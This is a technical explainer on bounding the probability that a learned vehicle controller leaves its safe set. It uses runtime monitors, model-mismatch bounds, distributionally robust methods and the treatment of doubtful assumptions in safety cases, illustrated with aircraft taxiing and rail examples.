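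A run without an alarm is harder to interpret than a run with one. The false-alarm limit caps the chance of an alarm when the certificate is valid, but it sets no minimum chance of an alarm when the certificate is invalid. The monitor may miss an invalid certificate because the run was too short, or because the certificate is wrong only in states that the vehicle did not visit. A vehicle can also leave the safe set without an alarm when the certificate is valid, since the certificate only limits how often the vehicle leaves.

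The monitor also needs to compute B from the true state. If it uses the position estimate from the network it is checking, glare that shifts the estimate could leave B looking normal while the aircraft drifts. Cao and colleagues leave partially observable systems to future work.

Certificates for very low probabilities can also delay detection. In the worked example with B(x) = exp(30(x² − 1)), B stays below 0.01 until the state is 92% of the way to the edge. Cao and colleagues cap the stake at 100 in their experiments, so M would hardly move before that point. Raising the cap would not weaken the false-alarm limit, but the supplier would have to test whether a higher cap makes detection early enough.

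Engineers can work out how much the absence of an alarm shows by measuring how often the monitor detects a particular change. Suppose that, in simulation, it raises an alarm in 80% of taxi runs when tyre grip is 20% below the model's value. If grip on a real taxiway had fallen that far, two independent runs would both pass without an alarm only 4% of the time. Two runs without an alarm are therefore fairly good evidence against that loss of grip, but not against a smaller loss or a change that nobody simulated.

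## The assumptions about the model and the environment

A monitor detects a change only if its designers chose to measure something the change affects. For changes it can't detect, the bound depends on what engineers assumed about the vehicle and its environment. If an assumption is false, the calculated bound and its confidence level stay the same, but the real probability of a violation may be far higher.

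The linear example, in which the controller halves the distance x from the centreline at every step, shows roughly how much higher. For independent gusts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the certificate exp(30(x² − 1)) gave a bound of 5.5×10⁻¹² over 100 steps. In each row of the table, one assumption fails and the others hold.

| Assumption | What happens instead | Real probability over 100 steps | Compared with the bound |
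|---|---|---|---|
| None broken | – | 4.7×10⁻¹⁶ | Far below it |
| Spread of the gusts | Gusts are 20% stronger | 5×10⁻¹¹ | 10 times |
| Vehicle dynamics | The controller removes 30% of the distance per step, not 50% | 9×10⁻¹¹ | 16 times |
| Sensed state | The position estimate is always off by 0.2 | 2×10⁻¹⁰ | 40 times |
| Initial state | The run starts at x = 0.9 | 1.9×10⁻⁸ | 3,500 times |
| Independence over time | One gust lasts for all 100 steps | 5.7×10⁻⁷ | 100,000 times |
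| Tails of the disturbance | With probability 10⁻⁶ per step, a gust carries the state out | 10⁻⁴ | 18 million times |

The rare gust raises the probability most, and ordinary recordings are unlikely to contain it.

### The vehicle and its sensors

Engineers know the equations of motion of aircraft and trains well, but not always the values of the parameters. Rain, rubber deposits and worn tyres change how sharply an aircraft turns for a given nosewheel angle. The best evidence for a model is a comparison of predicted and measured motion, one step at a time, on wet and dry surfaces and at light and heavy weights. If the errors grow towards the limits of the tested conditions, the equations probably omit something that matters beyond those limits.

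Many proofs also assume that the controller knows the true state. Speed measured from wheel rotation is too low when a train's wheels slide during braking. If the measured speed is 25 m/s but the true speed is 30 m/s, a computer that assumes a deceleration of 0.7 m/s² will calculate a stopping distance of 446 metres instead of 643. Wheels slide when grip is poor, so the assumption about braking is likely to fail at the same time. Suppliers can show how accurate a sensor is by comparing it with an independent reference, such as radar or surveyed positions, and reporting the errors separately for each condition.

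A discrete-time proof does not cover what happens between control steps. This matters little if the steps are short and regular. At 30 knots, with its nose 10 degrees off the taxiway's direction, an aircraft moves 0.27 metres sideways in a tenth of a second. If the computer misses three images in a row, the aircraft follows an old command for 0.4 seconds and moves 1.1 metres sideways. Engineers can shrink the safe set by the largest possible movement in one interval, but they then need evidence of how long an interval can last, which timing tests on the aircraft's own computer can supply.

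### The disturbance

A bell curve fitted to wind readings describes ordinary gusts well but may be badly wrong about rare ones. For example, an airport's wind mast may not record the engine blast from an aircraft turning ahead. On a railway, a short stretch of crushed leaves can reduce grip far below anything in the test data.

At ten steps a second, the rare gust in the table occurs about once every 28 hours of taxiing. Engineers would need 83 hours of taxiing, or 500 ten-minute taxis, without one to show at 95% confidence that its probability is below 10⁻⁶ per step. This calculation assumes the steps are independent, so the real requirement is higher.

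Dependence over time can be just as serious, even when every reading looks normal. In the table's long-gust example, the gust's strength comes from the same bell curve as before. But the gust keeps pushing the same way, so successive pushes don't average out and the state settles at twice the gust's size. Poor rail adhesion also persists, so a train that slides while braking for one signal may well slide at the next. Engineers can look for such patterns by checking whether the model's errors at successive steps have the same sign. They should use complete recordings, because shuffling the data removes these patterns.

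### Starting states and other traffic

An aircraft may enter a taxiway off-centre after leaving the runway fast, or the learned controller may take over halfway through a turn. In the linear example, the certificate still gives a valid bound for a start at 0.9, but the bound is 0.0033 instead of 5.5×10⁻¹². A simple remedy is to let the controller engage only within 0.2 of the centreline, which keeps the bound at 5.7×10⁻¹². The supplier then has to show that the system enforces this rule and measures the position accurately enough to do so.

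Other people can react to the controller, but most models draw the disturbance from a distribution that doesn't depend on the controller's command. Encounter models for collision avoidance are built from tracks of human-piloted aircraft. If a learned controller turns earlier than those pilots did, other pilots may respond in ways that the tracks don't contain. Similarly, car drivers who learn that a driverless train brakes for anything on a level crossing might take more chances. If they obstruct the crossing twice as often, collisions double even though the detector is as good as before.

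Recorded traffic cannot include such reactions. Engineers can simulate several kinds of response, including the most harmful one physically possible, and measure in service whether encounters become more frequent.

### The hazard and the operational design domain

A bound can be correct and still not cover some accidents if the safe set is defined wrongly. With h(x) = b² − y², the condition h(x) ≥ 0 keeps the wheels on the taxiway, but a wing tip can still hit a parked truck. For a train, a safe set based only on the distance to obstacles between the rails doesn't account for a person standing outside the rails but within the width of the train.

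A hazard assessment should find such gaps, and assessors can check it against past accidents. Suppose investigators reconstruct 40 taxiing accidents and find that in three of them the aircraft was inside the proposed safe set when it hit something. A controller with zero probability of leaving that set would not have prevented those three accidents.

The exposure also has to stay inside the operational design domain, in roughly the assumed proportions. Any performance guarantee on new data requires the inputs to fit the distribution identified during development, according to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean. The developer has to write the domain down before anyone can check this. Werner proposed a tabular language for describing the domain and tried the method on pyCASX,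 a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress its data. The resulting description was more detailed than others for the same use.

Describing the operating conditions in more detail makes test coverage harder to show. Eight conditions, such as light, rain and the state of the markings, with four values each, give 65,536 combinations. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, but they could still miss a failure that occurs only when low sun, wet concrete and worn paint are all present.

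Engineers can use recordings of real operations to estimate how often future operations will involve combinations of conditions that the recordings lack. Suppose they sort 3,000 taxi runs by combination of conditions and find 30 combinations that occur exactly once. The standard Good-Turing method divides 30 by 3,000 to estimate that about 1% of future taxi runs will involve an unrecorded combination. The estimate depends on future runs resembling past ones, so it no longer applies when the operator adds an airport. It also doesn't account for conditions that the engineers left out of the sorting.

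### The cost of a wrong model

A single inequality limits the damage from any mismatch in the one-step model, whatever its cause. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) defines it as

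D(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, taken over all events A.

Let P be the real distribution of the next state and Q the modelled one, and suppose they differ by at most η from every state in the safe set. Imagine running the real loop and the model side by side from the same start. Because the two distributions share all but η of their probability, one can draw the two next states together so that they are equal with probability at least 1−η. As long as the runs are in the same state, one can do this again at the next step. The probability that they have separated within T steps is therefore at most Tη. If they never separate, either both leave the safe set or both stay inside. Hence

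|real violation probability − modelled violation probability| ≤ Tη.

*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a result of this kind for controllers that plan with a learned model. If the model's distance from reality is at most ε/n per step, simulation in the model can estimate the safety probability over n steps to within ε. The paper tests its method on Atari games. *RECREG* (2026) applies a similar condition but measures the gap by the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the distance defined above. Anyone who takes a value of η from a paper should check which definition it uses.

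The rare gust changes the one-step distribution by 10⁻⁶ and raises the violation probability over 100 steps by almost exactly 100 × 10⁻⁶, so no smaller general limit is possible.

#### Why data cannot make η small enough

To add no more than 10⁻⁹ to the violation probability over an hour of 36,000 steps, η must be at most about 2.8×10⁻¹⁴.

For a model with a finite set S of states and a set A of actions, Goodall and Belardinelli derive how often one has to try each relevant action from a state to estimate its one-step distribution to within α by counting:

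m ≥ (|S|²/α²) ln(2|A||S|/δ).

With 1,000 states, ten actions, δ = 0.05 and α = 2.8×10⁻¹⁴, m exceeds 10³⁴. The formula gives a sufficient m, and a smaller one might do. But even a much easier task is infeasible. Showing with 95% confidence that one kind of gust missing from the model has a probability below 2.8×10⁻¹⁴ per step takes about 1.1×10¹⁴ independent steps without such a gust. That is three billion hours, as long as it would take to test the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour directly.

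Without assumptions about the shape of the wind speed distribution, readings can never establish a small η, because wind speed varies continuously. Devroye and Gyorfi (2002) present a theorem that, for any way of estimating a distribution from data, there is some distribution for which the total variation error stays above 1/4 at every sample size. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) notes a similar obstacle for discrete distributions with infinitely many possible outcomes, where no sample size is enough for all distributions.

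Total variation is also a poor guide to which mismatches are dangerous. Making the gusts 20% stronger changes their distribution by 0.088, so the formula allows an increase of 8.8, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. The real increase is 5×10⁻¹¹. The rare gust changes the distribution by much less but does far more harm. Goodall and Belardinelli remark that the limit may be needed only in the states that matter for safety, but an engineer has to know which states those are.

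### What physics can supply

Since data cannot supply the missing certainty, it has to come from knowledge of how the vehicle works. A physical limit on the disturbance is the most powerful kind. Suppose no gust in the linear example can exceed 0.4. Then

|x(k+1)| ≤ 0.5|x(k)| + 0.4,

and a run that starts within 0.8 of the centreline never goes further out. The violation probability is zero for any distribution of gusts within the limit, however long they last and in whatever order they come.

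The safety case then needs evidence for the limit. Engineers could calculate the sideways force of the strongest wind in which the aircraft may taxi, and the operator could keep it clear of other aircraft's engines. Recordings can help test the result. If gusts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, they would exceed 0.4 about twice an hour, and a few days of data would show that the limit was wrong.

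Knowing the direction of an effect helps too. A train with more grip can stop in a shorter distance, so its engineers need only a lower limit on grip, not the full distribution. ETCS uses this idea in its wet-rail factor. This reasoning fails for a controller that might overreact to good grip, so the supplier of a learned controller has to show that more grip never makes the train less safe.

Known equations also reduce the number of things to measure. If mass, tyre stiffness and steering delay are the only unknowns, a modest test programme can narrow down their values, though it cannot prove that there are no other unknowns.

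*Distributionally Robust Planning with L1 Adaptive Control* (2026) uses a second, low-level adaptive controller to keep the real vehicle close to its model by compensating for differences between the two. A theorem bounds how far the distribution of the real state can be from that of the modelled state, and the planner uses data only for the surroundings. The safety guarantee holds at each step where the planner finds a feasible plan. The paper leaves for future work a proof that the planner always finds one.

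### Bounds that allow for a wrong distribution

Engineers can compute the worst bound over a set of distributions instead of relying on a single one. How much this loosens the bound depends on which errors the set includes. These are the results for the linear example.

| What engineers assume | What the bound protects against | Bound over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One bell curve | Nothing beyond that curve | 5.5×10⁻¹² |
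| A standard deviation of up to 0.12 | Gusts up to 20% stronger, still bell-shaped | 6.4×10⁻⁹ |
| Total variation distance of up to 10⁻⁶ | Any new behaviour in one step in a million | 10⁻⁴ |
| Wasserstein distance of up to 0.001 | Small shifts in all gusts, or large shifts in a few | Above 0.1 |
| No gust above 0.4 | Any gusts within the limit | 0 |

Allowing for 20% stronger gusts requires a new certificate, exp(24(x² − 1)), because the old one fails near the edge of the safe set. The new bound is about 1,200 times higher. It is still useful for many purposes, but it protects against only one kind of error, underestimating the strength of the gusts.

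The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. Moving 1% of the gusts by 0.5 contributes 0.005. A distance of 0.001 is only a hundredth of the gusts' standard deviation, but in the worst case all of it comes from making a few gusts much stronger. At least one step in 1,000 could then have a gust strong enough to push the state out of the safe set, and the probability of this happening within 100 steps is about 10% or more. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the permitted distance would have to be of the order of 10⁻¹⁴ or less. In one dimension, the sampling error in this distance shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so establishing such a small distance from data alone would take more than 10²⁵ independent gusts.

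#### Methods and reported results

*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats control synthesis as a game in which an opponent chooses a distribution from a Wasserstein set at every step. The distribution can therefore change during a run, which covers changing weather. The aim is to find a controller whose safety probability exceeds a threshold whatever the opponent does. The paper also defines a barrier certificate for this setting.

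Interval models, built by dividing the state space into cells, can also allow for error in the estimated disturbance distribution. *Data-Driven Strategy Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Nonlinear Disturbances* (Gracia, Boskos and colleagues, 2024) enlarges the sets of transition probabilities in such a model to cover every disturbance distribution within a stated distance of the estimated one. Because the intervals in these models are independent of one another (*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems*, 2023), the worst case may combine transition probabilities that no single vehicle could have, which makes the bound conservative.

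Requiring full worst-case protection can leave an analyst without a usable certificate. When Wu and colleagues required a certificate to hold for every disturbance in a known, bounded range, they found a usable one in only three of their ten examples.

*Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by using a certified backup controller. At each decision, a filter searches for when to switch from the ordinary controller to the backup. It simulates sampled disturbances and compares the share of failures with a threshold that allows for a Wasserstein set. The researchers tried the filter on a simple vehicle model, a racing car and a fighter jet. The method makes robust checks practical during operation, but the engineer still has to justify the size of the set.

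In *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis of ARIA's project, Ammann includes imprecise probability models among the things the project's tools should handle. She expects that as AI agents produce more proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

### The arithmetic of doubt

However engineers choose the model, some doubt about it remains. Let q be the probability that an assumption fails, and r the violation probability when it does. If ε bounds the violation probability when the assumption holds, the most that a safety case can claim overall is

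(1−q)ε + qr, or about ε + qr when q is small.

If there is one chance in 1,000 that the rare gust exists, then qr is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, about 18,000 times the certificate's bound. A better certificate for the same model would not noticeably change the total.

If nobody can limit r, it has to be 1. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who has a doubt of x that a system's failure probability per demand is below y. In the worst case, the system fails on a randomly chosen demand with a probability of

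x + y − xy.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that survives 4,602 test demands without failing. This supports 99% confidence that the probability of failure per demand is below 10⁻³, if the tests represent real use and the testers would notice every failure. In the worst case, the program always fails if the claim is false, so the remaining 1% doubt raises the probability of failure to about 0.011, eleven times the claimed figure. Doubt about the two conditions would raise it further.

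Bishop and colleagues also examine a common informal argument, in which an assessor who is 99% confident in a claim of 10⁻⁵ treats the weaker claim of 10⁻³ as certain. The formula gives 0.010 for that assessor, ten times the claimed 10⁻³. To support 10⁻³, the assessor would need 99.9% confidence in the stronger claim. For a target of 10⁻⁹, the assessor's doubt would have to be below 10⁻⁹.

The worst case may be too pessimistic, but more realistic distributions of belief also raise the average failure probability. Bloomfield and colleagues asked 12 experts to judge a safety function. Three doubters gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was below 0.01, the upper limit of SIL 2 for such systems. Yet their average failure probability was about 0.01, because they placed the remaining 10% of their belief on much higher values.

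#### Arguing for q and r

Sometimes q is a frequency, such as the share of taxis during which fog closes in, which weather records can support. The estimate of unrecorded combinations is also a frequency. More often q represents doubt about something that is true of every taxi or of none, such as whether the tyre model overestimates grip on painted markings.

Such doubt does not average out over a fleet. If q is 1% and r is 10⁻⁵ per hour, qr is 10⁻⁷ per hour, but a fleet that flies three million hours a year will have either a violation rate of at most ε or about 30 violations a year. Operation would probably reveal the higher rate within weeks. If r were 10⁻⁷ per hour, the first violation could take ten years to appear, which makes this case more troublesome for a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

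Experience with similar models seldom justifies a very small q. By the rule of succession, which Littlewood and Strigini apply to development methods, 20 successful models out of 20 leave a 1 in 22 chance (4.5%) that the next one fails. To keep qr below 10⁻⁷, r must then be below about 2×10⁻⁶. Engineers can estimate r by repeating the calculation with the assumption broken, as in the table for the linear example. They can also reduce r with a fallback controller that doesn't depend on the same assumption. If they can't describe how the assumption might fail, they can't justify an r below 1.

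Another option is to require less reliability from the component in doubt. The British nuclear industry did this at the Sizewell B reactor in the early 1990s, as Bishop and colleagues recount. The software of the reactor's main protection system was supposed to fail in at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection. Regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing later supported it.

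#### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody can measure a 4.5% doubt about a tyre model, and an applicant under pressure could choose q and r to get the result they need. Bishop and colleagues concede that the effect of doubtful assumptions is hard to quantify and usually requires expert judgement. A figure based on judgement may also look more precise in a safety case than it is.

Leaving q out, however, amounts to setting it to zero, the most favourable guess available. Strigini (2025) argues that writing out the probabilities can expose an outlandish claim, and can also show that a similar, usually more modest claim might be provable with evidence that someone still has to find. A study group on nuclear safety discussed a principle that assessors should be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in a claim, but the principle had not been adopted when Bishop and colleagues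 wrote.

The judgement doesn't have to rest on numbers alone. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence from four perspectives, including the logical soundness of the argument and probability. A reviewer can reject a safety case because a step in the argument doesn't follow, whatever value the applicant gives to q.

An applicant can also use rough figures to set priorities. In the linear example, a position error of 0.2 gives an r of 2×10⁻¹⁰, so it adds at most that much to the total, even if the error is certain to occur. The rare gust has an r of 10⁻⁴, so it adds more unless its q is below two in a million. An applicant who can't say whether that q is 1% or 0.01% still knows to investigate the gust first.
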